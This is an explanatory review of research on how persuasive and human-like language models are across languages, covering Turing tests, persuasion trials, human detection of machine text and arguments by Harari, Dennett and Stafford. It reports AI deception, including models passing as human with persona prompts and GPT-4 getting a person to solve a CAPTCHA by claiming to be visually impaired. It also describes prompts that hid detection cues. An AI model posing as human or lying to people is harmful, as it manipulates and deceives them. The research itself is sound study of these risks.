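# How persuasive and human-like language models are, and how this varies across languages

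## What persuasiveness and human-likeness mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who chat with one sometimes mistake it for a person, and sometimes change their opinions. Human-likeness is the extent to which people take a model's output for a person's. Persuasiveness is how much contact with a model changes people's attitudes or actions, compared with a control group. A model can have either quality without the other. For example, a chatbot may change people's minds even when they know it is a machine.

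Most of what researchers know about either ability comes from English speakers. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that earlier experiments on AI persuasion mostly sampled people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Whether the findings hold for someone chatting in Finnish, Hindi or Arabic depends partly on the models and the people.

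### Fluency, and why it differs between languages

Fluent writing is grammatical, natural and right in tone for its language and setting, even if its content is false. Fluency is also narrower than command of a language, as *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found by testing more than 50 models in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote sentences around difficult points of grammar, and the models had to say whether each sentence contained an error. One practice sentence, *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen* ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"), has the wrong case ending (it should be *Thaimaahan*), but three of the five models on a trial panel accepted it. In the main test, the best model scored 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linguists had kept the sentences that fooled the trial panel most often, so the score is a poor guide to how often a model makes such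 mistakes in its own writing, which is all that a reader sees.

A second task in the same benchmark is closer to ordinary use. Models translated English sentences into 29 other languages and back again, and a panel of model judges (language models that rate text in place of people) compared the results with the originals. Quality closely followed the amount of text in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used to train language models. English makes up 41% of its pages, German 6.0%, Japanese 5.7%, Polish 2.0%, Arabic 0.65% and Finnish 0.37%. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English.

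The correlation was 0.86 with the share on a logarithmic scale, so ratios between shares matter rather than differences. The share falls about ninefold from German to Arabic and about twelvefold from Arabic to Nepali (0.053%), so the two steps should lower quality by roughly the same amount. However, the archive is only a stand-in for what developers actually use. Burkert and colleagues placed Arabic and Korean in their top tier despite their low shares, because the leading laboratories put dedicated work into both. They also found that newer models are narrowing the penalty for low-resource languages, which have comparatively little training text.

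Language models currently perform much worse in low-resource languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 for translation quality across well-resourced languages and 75.4 across low-resource African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Easy tasks can hide such a gap. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic puzzles in several languages and found near-perfect scores in all of them on easy puzzles, with differences appearing only on harder ones. A model that seems equally good at small talk in two languages may therefore still be better at making a long argument in one of them.

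The difference between formal and everyday language is a separate problem. Modern Standard Arabic, the written norm, differs greatly from the varieties people speak at home, so a grammar test in it does not measure how well a model handles Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Finnish has a similar if smaller split, and Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, suspected that the Finnish on the public web may not represent everyday usage. Some models do worse on informal text. In the round-trip translation test, GLM-5 scored 86.4 on science and engineering abstracts and 73.4 on informal text, while Gemini 3 Flash scored nearly the same on both (90.5 and 89.5).

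### Guessing who wrote a text

The simplest way to measure human-likeness is to show people a text and ask whether a human or a language model wrote it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of nine languages this question in four formats. The chance of answering correctly by random guessing is not the same in every format.

| What the judge sees | Possible answers | Correct by pure guessing |
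|---|---|---|
| One text | human; machine | 50% |
| Two texts, exactly one by a human | first; second | 50% |
| Three texts, exactly one by a human | first; second; third | 33% |
| Two texts, each by a human or a machine | only the first is human; only the second; both; neither | 25% |

The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing at random, which is one divided by the number of possible answers. An accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing in the top two rows, a little better in the third and much better in the fourth. With 100 two-way judgements, a guesser will get between 40 and 60 right about 19 times in 20, so a score of 56 is no evidence of skill.

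In the one-text format, accuracy can also depend on the proportion of human texts. A judge who always answers "human" will score 50% if half the texts are human and 80% if four fifths are. Reporting accuracy separately for human and machine texts helps, but either figure alone can mislead. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese web survey whose participants recognised human text as human only 31.5% of the time. They may have been bad at the task, or they may have tended to label any text as machine-written, in which case they would have done well on the machine-written half.

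### Turing tests and the identification ratio

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. In it, a judge holds a typed conversation instead of reading a finished text. In the two-party version, the judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it was a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and says which is the person.

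Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, explain why the three-party version is probably stricter. The judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's, whereas a two-party judge has to rely on an idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one partner is a machine, so they can't call both human. Earlier results are consistent with this. Two-party judges mistook GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, while three-party judges correctly identified older models in more than 90% of games. But the models were also different, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

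The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Guessing gives 50%, and a higher rate means judges found the machine more convincing than the actual person. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a persona prompt, instructions to answer as a particular kind of person (here a shy young one who used slang). Without the persona it won 36%, so a win rate measures a model together with its prompt.

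A win rate near 50% could also mean that the judges were bored or bad at the task. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It won only 23% of its games, so the judges could evidently tell a person from a machine when the machine was weak enough.

Some judges will not commit themselves, and the win rate has no place for them. Sociologists who use the game to study social groups therefore prefer the identification ratio, which Segersven and Henttonen used for their Finnish test:

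identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

If 60 of 100 judges are right, 30 are wrong and 10 are undecided, the ratio is (60 − 30) / 100, or 0.30. With 45 right, 45 wrong and 10 undecided, it is 0, the chance level. With 30 right, 60 wrong and 10 undecided, it is −0.30, meaning the judges mostly took the machine for the person. Perfect identification gives 1. In the Finnish test, 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided gave a ratio of 0.03. If nobody is undecided, the ratio equals twice the accuracy minus one, so a machine with a 73% win rate, whose judges were right 27% of the time, would have a ratio of −0.46.

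Two details affect comparisons between studies. First, random guessing gives a ratio of zero only when there are two possible answers; with three, it gives −0.33. Second, researchers must decide which verdicts count as undecided. Segersven and Henttonen included every verdict with the lowest confidence rating, so hesitant right answers did not count as correct. Another team could count them as correct and report a higher ratio from the same verdicts.

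### Rating how human a chatbot seems

People can also rate a chatbot's human-likeness when they know it is an AI. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) told participants in ten countries that they would chat with an AI system. After talking with it for about four minutes, participants rated it from 1 ("completely machine-like") to 5 ("completely humanlike"). Because they knew it was an AI, the rating captures anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine.

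Such a rating has no right answer and no chance level. The midpoint, 3, means "neither" rather than a guess, and an average of 4 cannot be converted into a win rate. People in a country that gives high ratings may still be very good at telling machines from humans.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Akbulut and colleagues treat persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. They treat manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. By this standard, a model that claims to be human in a Turing test is deceptive, even if it doesn't change anyone's political views.

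Researchers cannot tell from a change of attitude alone which kind of influence produced it. A ten-point shift could come from sound arguments or invented ones, so they have to examine the conversation itself, for instance by extracting its fact-checkable claims and looking them up.

### The standard persuasion experiment

A model judge can rate how persuasive an argument looks. Its effect on a reader depends on who the reader is and what they already thought. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, gives this as the reason why the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, regards randomised trials with people as the best evidence. A series of such trials in the United Kingdom, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, shows the usual sequence:

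1. Participants state their attitude before the conversation. They rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, and the score was the average of three such questions.
2. A computer assigns each participant to a group at random. The treated group will talk to a persuader, and the control group will talk to a chatbot about something unrelated to the issue.
3. The conversation takes place. Here it ran for two to ten exchanges, with a median length of 14 minutes.
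4. Participants answer the same attitude questions again.
5. Some time later, the researchers ask once more. In this case they waited five to ten months, by which time the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, age, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference at the end must come from the conversation or from chance. The rating at the start reduces the effect of chance, because researchers can adjust for where each person began.

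The chat about an unrelated topic is an active control. People may change their answers because they have seen the question before, or because 15 minutes with a pleasant chatbot has put them in a good mood. These influences affect the control group too, so subtracting its average from the treated group's removes them. In an invented example, both groups start at an average of 50, the treated group ends at 62 and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points, rather than the 12 points by which the treated group rose.

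Percentage points are differences on the 0 to 100 scale, or differences between two shares. If 30% of the treated group and 18% of the control group sign a petition, the effect is 12 percentage points, which is a relative increase of two thirds. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move.

Effects from different studies are comparable only if the studies used similar control groups. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one side, as the chatbot did. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material. The same chatbot would probably show a smaller effect in this comparison than in a comparison with small talk.

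### Attitudes, intentions and actions

Studies also differ in what they count as success. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the early experiments and found outcomes that ranged from change of opinion and intended behaviour to engagement and how persuasive a message seemed. Seeming persuasive is quite different from persuading, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion.

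An attitude is what someone thinks of an issue, an intention is what they say they will do, and an action is what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured all three separately. Participants rated their support for a real petition and then said whether they wished to sign it. Those who said yes counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Other experiments measure action with money, such as how much of a £1 bonus a participant gives to charity.

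Attitudes are easier to measure than actions, but a model's effect on one may not predict its effect on the other. In the first petition experiment, the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it had a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. These actions took little effort and were part of a paid survey, so the relation may be different for voting or vaccination. Even so, a finding that a model shifts attitudes less in one language than in another would not show whether it also moves fewer people to act.

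### Why a gap between countries is not yet a gap between languages

Suppose a model shifts attitudes by 10 points in an English-language experiment in Britain and by 6 points in a Hindi-language one in India. The gap may mean that models are less persuasive in Hindi, but almost everything else about the two experiments could also have differed.

Human-likeness ratings can differ between countries even when the language is the same. In the ten-country study, participants in the United States and Nigeria all used English and talked to the same model, GPT-4o. Nigeria fell into a group of countries with an average human-likeness rating of 3.98, and the United States into a group with an average of 3.29. If the Nigerian participants had used Yoruba, the difference might have been attributed to language. Participants chose their own everyday topics, however, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge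 that this may have affected the ratings.

If the two experiments use different models, the comparison is even less reliable, because the choice of model matters more in some languages than in others. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models on medical questions. The scores of the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 percentage points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu, so changing the model might affect a Zulu result much more than an English one. The dates of the experiments also matter. Between a 2023 study in English and a 2026 study in Finnish, models improved and people had three more years of practice at reading their output.

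People also differ in how much experience they have with machine-written text. In *M4* (2023), six people tried to spot machine-written English, and one native speaker of Chinese did much better than another, perhaps because they better understood how models write. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal, since each person judged a few dozen texts at most. Segersven and Henttonen list four things that jointly decide the result of a Turing test: the judge's experience with how models write, the model's competence in the field, its prompt, and the signs of membership that the human participants share.

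The kind of text can matter more than all of this. In the study by Wang and colleagues, an Arabic speaker judged 50.1% of dialect tweets correctly, while accuracy on one set of Arabic news articles was 92.7%. Both were nominally in Arabic, but the tweets were short and came one at a time, whereas the articles came in pairs. A researcher who compared Arabic tweets with English news would find a very large "language gap" caused by differences in the text and the test format.

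Differences in how people use rating scales can distort comparisons between countries. People in some populations readily choose the ends of a scale, while people in others keep to the middle. A control group corrects for a tendency to answer high or low, because both groups share it, but not for a tendency to use a narrow range of the scale. If people in one country use only the middle half, a change of mind that would show up as 10 points elsewhere will show up as 5. Chance also makes comparisons uncertain. If the British and Indian effects differ by 4 points and each has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points, so there may be no real difference.

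### A design that would isolate language

The cleanest design for comparing languages is to randomly assign bilingual participants to one of their two languages. This balances experience with AI and habits in using rating scales across the two groups, on average. The model, its instructions, the task, the topics and the data collection period stay the same. Each language has its own control group, so that researchers can compare the effect in English with the effect in Hindi, rather than just the final ratings.

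Small design flaws can undermine these measurements. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of people who switch between four languages, the chatbot opened every conversation in English, which plausibly increased the use of English. Participants also talked to one of two models depending on which session they attended, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the group. *Beyond Bilingual* calls varying the opening language the most important next step.

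*Mind the Gap!* (2025) comes close to the ideal design. Its bilingual participants wrote charity advertisements with an AI assistant in both English and Spanish. Some started with English and others with Spanish, and each group had equal numbers of native English and native Spanish speakers. The study mainly examined how people used the assistant, but the same design would suit a persuasion experiment. For most other language pairs, however, bilinguals are very hard to find on the usual survey platforms. They may also be younger, more educated or more used to English-language technology than their neighbours, so the results may not hold for people who speak only Hindi, for example.

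The fallback is to match speakers of the two languages on age, education, politics and use of AI, and to randomise who meets the persuader within each language. This is weaker because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a language they do not speak, so the matched speakers may differ in ways that nobody measured.

Even a clean result with bilinguals can reflect two causes. The model may write worse in Hindi, or people may respond differently to any argument they read in Hindi. Adding messages by skilled human writers in both languages would separate the two. Suppose the model's effect falls from 10 points in English to 6 in Hindi. If the human writers' effect is 8 points in both languages, the likely cause is the model's Hindi. If their effect also falls by 4 points, from 8 to 4, the cause is the readers or the setting.

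## Three views on whether fluent language is enough to deceive people

How much a model's fluency in Hindi or Finnish matters depends on how fluent writing affects readers. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think fluent writing is enough to deceive people on a large scale. Several researchers who study persuasion think it is now too common to make much difference, and that persuasion depends on facts, arguments and a willing audience. Others doubt that there is a general answer, because a text that convinces one community may not convince another.

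Some of the disagreement arises because people have different kinds of deception in mind. A scammer's bot may only need to deceive people about who is writing, while a propagandist can succeed by deceiving them about what the world is like.

### Fluency is enough

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People judge strangers online mostly by what they write.
2. Language models can now write what a person would write.
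3. A copy of a model costs almost nothing, so one operator can hold thousands of conversations at once.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to deceive a great many people can now do so.

The Turing tests by Jones and Bergen are the main evidence that models can write like people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says it is relatively easy to prompt models to be indistinguishable from humans, and that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is a person. He calls the test "a game about lying" for the models, and thinks they are really good at it. Bergen says plenty of people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products.

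Bergen also thinks the models passed because they made humanlike mistakes, not because they showed off their knowledge. Flawless prose can give a machine away, so tone probably matters more than grammar. The models also needed a persona prompt to do well, and Bergen suspects they are less good at working out how to seem human without one. This is a small obstacle for a deceiver, who can write the prompt once and reuse it, and in the Finnish test the model wrote its own prompt.

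The historian Yuval Noah Harari made this argument before these results, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), an essay first published in The Economist. He starts from the claim that almost all human culture is made of language. Human rights, gods and money exist because people tell and believe stories about them, he argues, so a machine that tells stories better than the average person could change any of them. Harari imagines people arguing about abortion or the war in Ukraine with a bot they think is a person. Trying to change the bot's opinions is pointless, but the bot can refine its messages until it changes theirs. He adds that models could form intimate relationships with millions of people and use that intimacy to influence them, or become the only adviser people consult about everything.

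Only the secret bot has to hide that it is an AI. Harari's example of intimacy is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and who lost his job over it. Harari's first proposed regulation, which would require AI to disclose that it is AI, would stop the secret bot but would not have helped Lemoine, who knew that LaMDA was a machine.

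A few weeks later, the philosopher Daniel Dennett published an essay in The Atlantic that amplified Harari's concerns, as Schliesser noted in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023). Dennett's "counterfeit people" are AI systems that pass for real people in digital settings. In the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people will undermine it by capturing citizens' attention and exploiting their fears. He says citizens will then either adopt policies that leave them open to more manipulation or stop paying attention altogether.

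Dennett adds that the damage to trust will be enormous even if people learn reliable ways to expose the counterfeits. The harm therefore doesn't require a bot to fool any particular person. Similarly, people who know that forged banknotes are in circulation begin to doubt the genuine ones. In a Tufts Now interview, *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), Dennett ranked this loss of trust above the threat to jobs and the changes to warfare. He also expected the problem to grow without anyone planning it, because software makes accurate copies of itself, some copies vary, and the variants that spread best become common. He compared them to rats and bedbugs, which thrive alongside people who don't control their breeding.

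He proposed outlawing both making counterfeit people and passing them on. He also wanted a watermark like those that protect most of the world's currencies, severe penalties for removing it, and liability for the companies that make the systems.

Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, reduces the essay to two premises: that the law should ban and severely punish whatever risks destroying democracy or freedom, and that making counterfeit people carries this risk. The argument is weak because it doesn't specify how large the risk must be. If a slight risk is enough, the law should have banned the printing press too. If the risk has to be substantial, the argument needs evidence of how often people are fooled and what happens to them afterwards, and there was little of that in 2023. Dennett's example in the interview was a safety test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA,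 a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, by claiming to be visually impaired.

Some readers of Daily Nous objected, drawing on Dennett's own philosophy of mind. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict what it will do. These readers asked why a chatbot is counterfeit if people find it useful to treat it as real. Others replied, rightly it seems, that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. A chatbot could have a few real beliefs and still be a counterfeit person, and his argument depends only on people thinking they are dealing with a human being when they are not.

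### Something other than fluency does the work

Nearly all leading models write fluent English, so fluency can't explain why some change people's minds much more than others, or why the same model is more persuasive with some instructions than with others. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared many models and instructions in conversations with British adults. They attributed much of the difference to how much information a model provides.

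This reasoning may not apply to languages that models write badly, where a lack of fluency could limit the models' persuasiveness. An experiment in which every model is fluent cannot show whether persuasion requires fluency, because fluency could be necessary and still explain none of the differences between the models.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive* (2025), thinks it is good news that information matters so much to persuasion. He argues that models have no magic words and persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. Other people can check that evidence. Fact-checkers, the media and people in ordinary conversation challenge false claims, and someone persuaded by a model will probably soon hear from the other side. People will also come to distrust models that spread lies. Stafford therefore expects that, in the long run, whoever has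 the case that best fits the truth will have the advantage. He compares models to books, which have been able to spread lies for thousands of years without making truth irrelevant.

Stafford also considers a pessimistic reply, that each political side gathers facts to support its position and invents those it can't find. He accepts that language models could make this worse, but doubts that the value of facts will fall to zero.

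The comparison with books offers limited reassurance, because a chatbot's errors are harder to expose. Readers of a book all see the same text, usually under an author's name, so critics can point out its errors in public. Chatbot conversations are private, and the claims may differ from one person to the next. The University of Oxford also reports that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Stafford also notes this and adds that the inaccuracy did not seem to increase persuasion. But if people respond to claims that merely look like facts, a fluent model that can produce endless claims of this kind may give someone most of what they need to deceive people.

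Stafford's remedy also depends on people knowing that they are talking to a model. Distrusting models doesn't protect someone who mistakes a bot for a neighbour. If people respond by distrusting every stranger, the result is the collapse of trust that Dennett feared.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, focuses more on the audience. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts that chatbots can out-persuade experienced campaigners in experiments, and that persuasion is now very cheap in theory. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, because getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He also treats manipulation as quite different from persuasion, rather than as a form of it, so evidence that models persuade well does not automatically show that they manipulate well.

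Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues share the concern about attention. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that they think long conversations full of information may be the hardest to bring about in real life, and that there are probably psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. But they are more worried than Stafford, and warn that persuasive models could help people who want to spread radical ideologies or stir up unrest abroad.

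Harari asked readers to imagine what mass-produced political content might do to the American election of 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews that year's elections and argues that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. This is evidence against the early forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which are more capable and have many more users.

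### It depends on the community

Segersven and Henttonen start from the sociological imitation game, in which outsiders try to pass as members of a group while real members question them. Sociologists have used this version of Turing's format to study people for two decades. Members spot the outsider when their ability to tell insiders from outsiders exceeds the outsider's fluency. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found majority Finns difficult to imitate.

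Much of what members of a social world know is tacit, meaning they learned it by taking part and might struggle to write it down. Segersven and Henttonen cite a Turing test among rock climbers in which a model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In their account, a successful imitator has shown credible membership in a particular social world. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block objected that a machine might pass the Turing test by surface mimicry alone. Segersven and Henttonen think this objection underrates how much competence a fluent conversation takes.

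"Fluency" therefore means different things in these arguments. A model can learn correct and natural Finnish from text. It is harder to learn what a Finn of a certain age would find funny, embarrassing or too obvious to mention, although a model can learn some of this too, because people write about it.

If passing depends on the community, a model that passes among Americans in English may fail among Finns in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen predicted this before collecting their data, and they were wrong. They attribute the result partly to the judges' outdated ideas of what models can do. This is plausible, but an account that includes the model, its prompt, the community and the judges' experience can explain almost any result afterwards. It is most useful for predicting where a model will fail.

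Schimmelpfennig and colleagues make a similar case about trust. They argue that there is no "universal AI experience", and that the risk of misplaced trust comes from how a design and a culture combine. Companies that want engagement and critics who fear misplaced trust often both assume that people will engage more with a chatbot, and trust it more, if it seems more human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that human-likeness increases trust only when people also see the system as competent and as sharing their goals. They therefore prefer rules that fit the use and the population to blanket restrictions.

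It is hard to predict how a culture will respond. Participants in Japan reacted badly to one of the more humanlike chatbots, even though Japanese Buddhists have held funerals for robot dogs, which might suggest that humanlike machines would be welcome there. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the results are weak evidence about bots that pose as people or try to defraud them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues want persuasion and fraud tested next.

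### Where the views agree and where they part

These views can largely be true at once, since fluency may be enough to pass as a person but too little to change a vote. A fraudster who poses as a bank clerk may need a believable manner and one false claim, whereas a campaigner has to overcome opinions people have held for years. Jones and Bergen's own findings also fit the view that community matters. Students at UC San Diego were slightly better judges than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus.

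Dennett called counterfeit people the most dangerous artifacts in human history, but Stafford thinks people should have no special fear of language models. Who is closer to the truth depends on several questions that experiments can at least partly answer.

One question is whether people can recognise machine-written text. If they can't, they cannot apply the distrust that Stafford relies on. Segersven and Henttonen emphasise experience with AI, which implies that the ability comes with practice. If so, the risk of deception may be greatest where models have improved faster than people realise.

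Another question is whether seeming human makes a chatbot more persuasive. Harari expects intimacy to be the most efficient political weapon. If a chatbot that says it is a machine persuades just as well as one that seems human, pretending to be human matters mainly for fraud and for getting people to listen in the first place.

It is also unclear whether models persuade people through the information they give or through the confident, specific way they present it. The two are hard to separate because a model that gives more facts usually also sounds better informed.

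The three views imply different things about other languages. If fluency is enough, a model should become dangerous in each language as soon as it writes that language well. If information is what persuades people, a model's influence should depend on how much information it has about local issues and on whether people there trust it. If everything depends on the community, a model's success in Finnish does little to predict how it will do in Hindi, or even with another group of Finnish speakers.

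Finally, effects measured in the laboratory may not hold outside it. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, which removes the difficulty Simon describes of getting people's attention. Experiments could also miss the harm that worried Dennett most, which is that people begin to doubt the strangers they meet online. An experiment compares people who talked to a persuader with people who did not, so it would not reveal a doubt that both groups share.

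## Can people recognise machine-written text in their own language?

The distrust that Stafford relies on requires people to recognise machine-written text. They can ask questions in a conversation, but with a finished text, such as a news article or a comment on a government website, they have only the words to judge by. In the experiments so far, success in recognising machine-written text has depended far more on the reader and the kind of text than on the language.

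### Guesswork in three countries

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each participant judged either recordings, pictures or texts. The text group read 30 short news items in their own language. Half came from a national news organisation, and GPT-3 wrote the other half from a headline and a short summary.

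Readers' average accuracy in telling machine-written from human-written text was 51.5% in the United States, 54.5% in Germany and 52.5% in China, compared with 50% for guessing. Most readers guessed, and they tended to assume a human author. Americans judged 73% of the human-written texts to be human work, but also 70% of the machine-written ones. Germans were a little more suspicious and accepted 59% of the machine-written texts as human. Frank and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have written worse German because it had seen less of it. If so, this raised German readers' accuracy only about three percentage points above that of Americans.

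These results are out of date. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and the survey ended two months before the launch of ChatGPT, so most participants probably had little practice reading machine-written text. Models now write much better and readers have had more practice, so accuracy today could be higher or lower.

### What experts can do

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well people can do at best, so they used 19 native speakers who studied language models or worked with them, from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. These judges assessed almost 9,000 examples from 16 collections of text in nine languages. The machine-written versions came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several models built for a particular language. Average accuracy was 87.6%, which Wang and colleagues present as a challenge to the view that people can only guess. The table gives some of the results,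 and guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Text | Judges | What they saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian news | 1 | pairs | 100% |
| Chinese answers from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 5 | pairs | 99.6% |
| Hindi news | 1 | pairs | 85.2% |
| Vietnamese news summaries | 1 | pairs | 80.3% |
| Russian academic summaries | 1 | single texts | 80.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | 2 | pairs | 79.7% |
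| Vietnamese Wikipedia | 1 | pairs | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | 1 | single texts | 50.1% |

Expertise probably explains much of the difference from the earlier survey. Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 test with GPT-3.5 in which experts got more than 90% right on average, while amateurs got 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. The gap of about 40 points between experts and amateurs was much larger than the six-point gap between languages, which may be chance because there were only nine amateurs.

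The best results in English also come from hand-picked readers. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers recruited people who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers. To count as an expert, a recruit had to judge at least 54 of 60 trial articles correctly. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, five such readers together made only one error on 300 articles. Most people who come across a machine-written article have neither that background nor that practice.

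### What gives machine-written text away

The judges in the nine-language study named several cues, including concrete detail and local culture. Human writers gave names, dates, figures and sources, while the models tended to stay general. Hindi journalists used idioms and a good deal of Urdu vocabulary, which GPT-4o avoided. In Japanese, GPT-4o often wrote news in the polite *desu/masu* style, although newspapers use the plain one.

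Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood than the models' texts. Chinese pupils wrote about being sad, angry or lost, while the models' essays were neutral or cheerful and ordered their points with "first", "then" and "finally". In Kazakh, GPT-4o kept ending sentences with the same formal phrase, *bolyp tabylady*.

A cue that works in one language can mislead in another. English words in a Hindi article suggested a machine, but in Arabic news they suggested a human, because Arab journalists used English for technical terms and GPT-4o used Arabic.

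Some cues came from the way the researchers had prepared the texts. The judge of articles from the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 relied mainly on paragraph breaks, because GPT-4o's articles had them and the human ones were single unbroken blocks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the human texts may have lost their formatting during collection and conversion. The judge of the Italian texts needed only two or three examples to notice that the models always put the headline between double asterisks, which a deceiver could remove in seconds.

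Even concrete detail is a less reliable cue than it seems. In most of the news tasks, the model received only a headline, so it could not know who had been hurt or when. A propagandist could supply these facts or tell the model to make them up.

To test how well instructions could hide these cues, the judges wrote new prompts that described them and told the models, for example, to include specific details, avoid bullet points and vary the structure. When the same judges tried again on 13 collections, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. On the Youm7 articles it fell from 92.7% to 52%, about the same as guessing. On Hindi news, where the new prompt gave GPT-4o the original article as a reference, it fell from 85.2% to 66%. Chinese answers remained easy to spot, with 94.3% accuracy.

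Cultural knowledge was the hardest thing to add. GPT-4o failed to identify Stephen King's novel *It* from its Kazakh title, attributed the book to a prominent Kazakh author and produced false plot details. The new prompts also introduced other signs that the text was machine-written. Arabic tweets ended in irrelevant hashtags, and Arabic news articles contained phone numbers such as 123456789.

The judges needed practice to notice the new patterns. In Chinese, they needed about 25 pairs. The Italian judge noticed some habits only after 100 texts and others after more than 200. Someone who reads a single post by a stranger gets no such practice, so even 72.5% probably overstates how well these experts would do in everyday life.

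### Why these results do not rank the languages

Wang and colleagues report that people's accuracy at recognising machine-written text was above average in Chinese, English, Arabic, Italian and Russian, and below average in Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese. One would expect the opposite if people recognised machine-written text by its bad writing. Models have much less training text in Kazakh than in English, so their Kazakh should be worse and easier to spot.

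The kind of text explains the differences in accuracy better than the language does. In Vietnamese, the clearest case, accuracy was 80.3% on news summaries and 50.7% on Wikipedia introductions, although both tasks used the same model (GPT-4o), format and number of examples. That gap of about 30 points is larger than most of the gaps between languages. The journalists' summaries included dates and places that GPT-4o could not have inferred from the headline. Wikipedia, however, is a standard source of training text, so GPT-4o had probably learned both the facts and the style.

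Accuracy in Arabic is above average only without the tweets. With them, the four Arabic results average 81%. The tweets were in four dialects, and a single undergraduate judged all 900. Two thirds were machine-written, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%. The judge took most of the Gulf and Levantine tweets for human, including 85% of those that GPT-4o had written in Levantine. GPT-4o may write convincing Levantine, or the judge may have known that dialect less well. A second judge from the region could have helped to settle this.

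The Japanese result is uncertain for a different reason, which is that Wang and colleagues report it as 86.4% in their main table and 62% in an appendix. Their overall average of 87.6% is consistent only with the lower figure (the higher one would give 88.8%), although this doesn't prove that the lower one is correct. The researchers also removed line breaks and other obvious formatting from the Japanese texts, so these judges lacked a cue that was very helpful in Arabic and Italian.

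The Kazakh and Vietnamese tests both used Wikipedia text, but accuracy was 29 points higher in Kazakh. This may mean that GPT-4o writes worse Kazakh than Vietnamese, but the prompts also differed. The Vietnamese prompt told GPT-4o to write as a Wikipedia contributor and match the length of the original, while the Kazakh prompt just asked for one paragraph on the topic.

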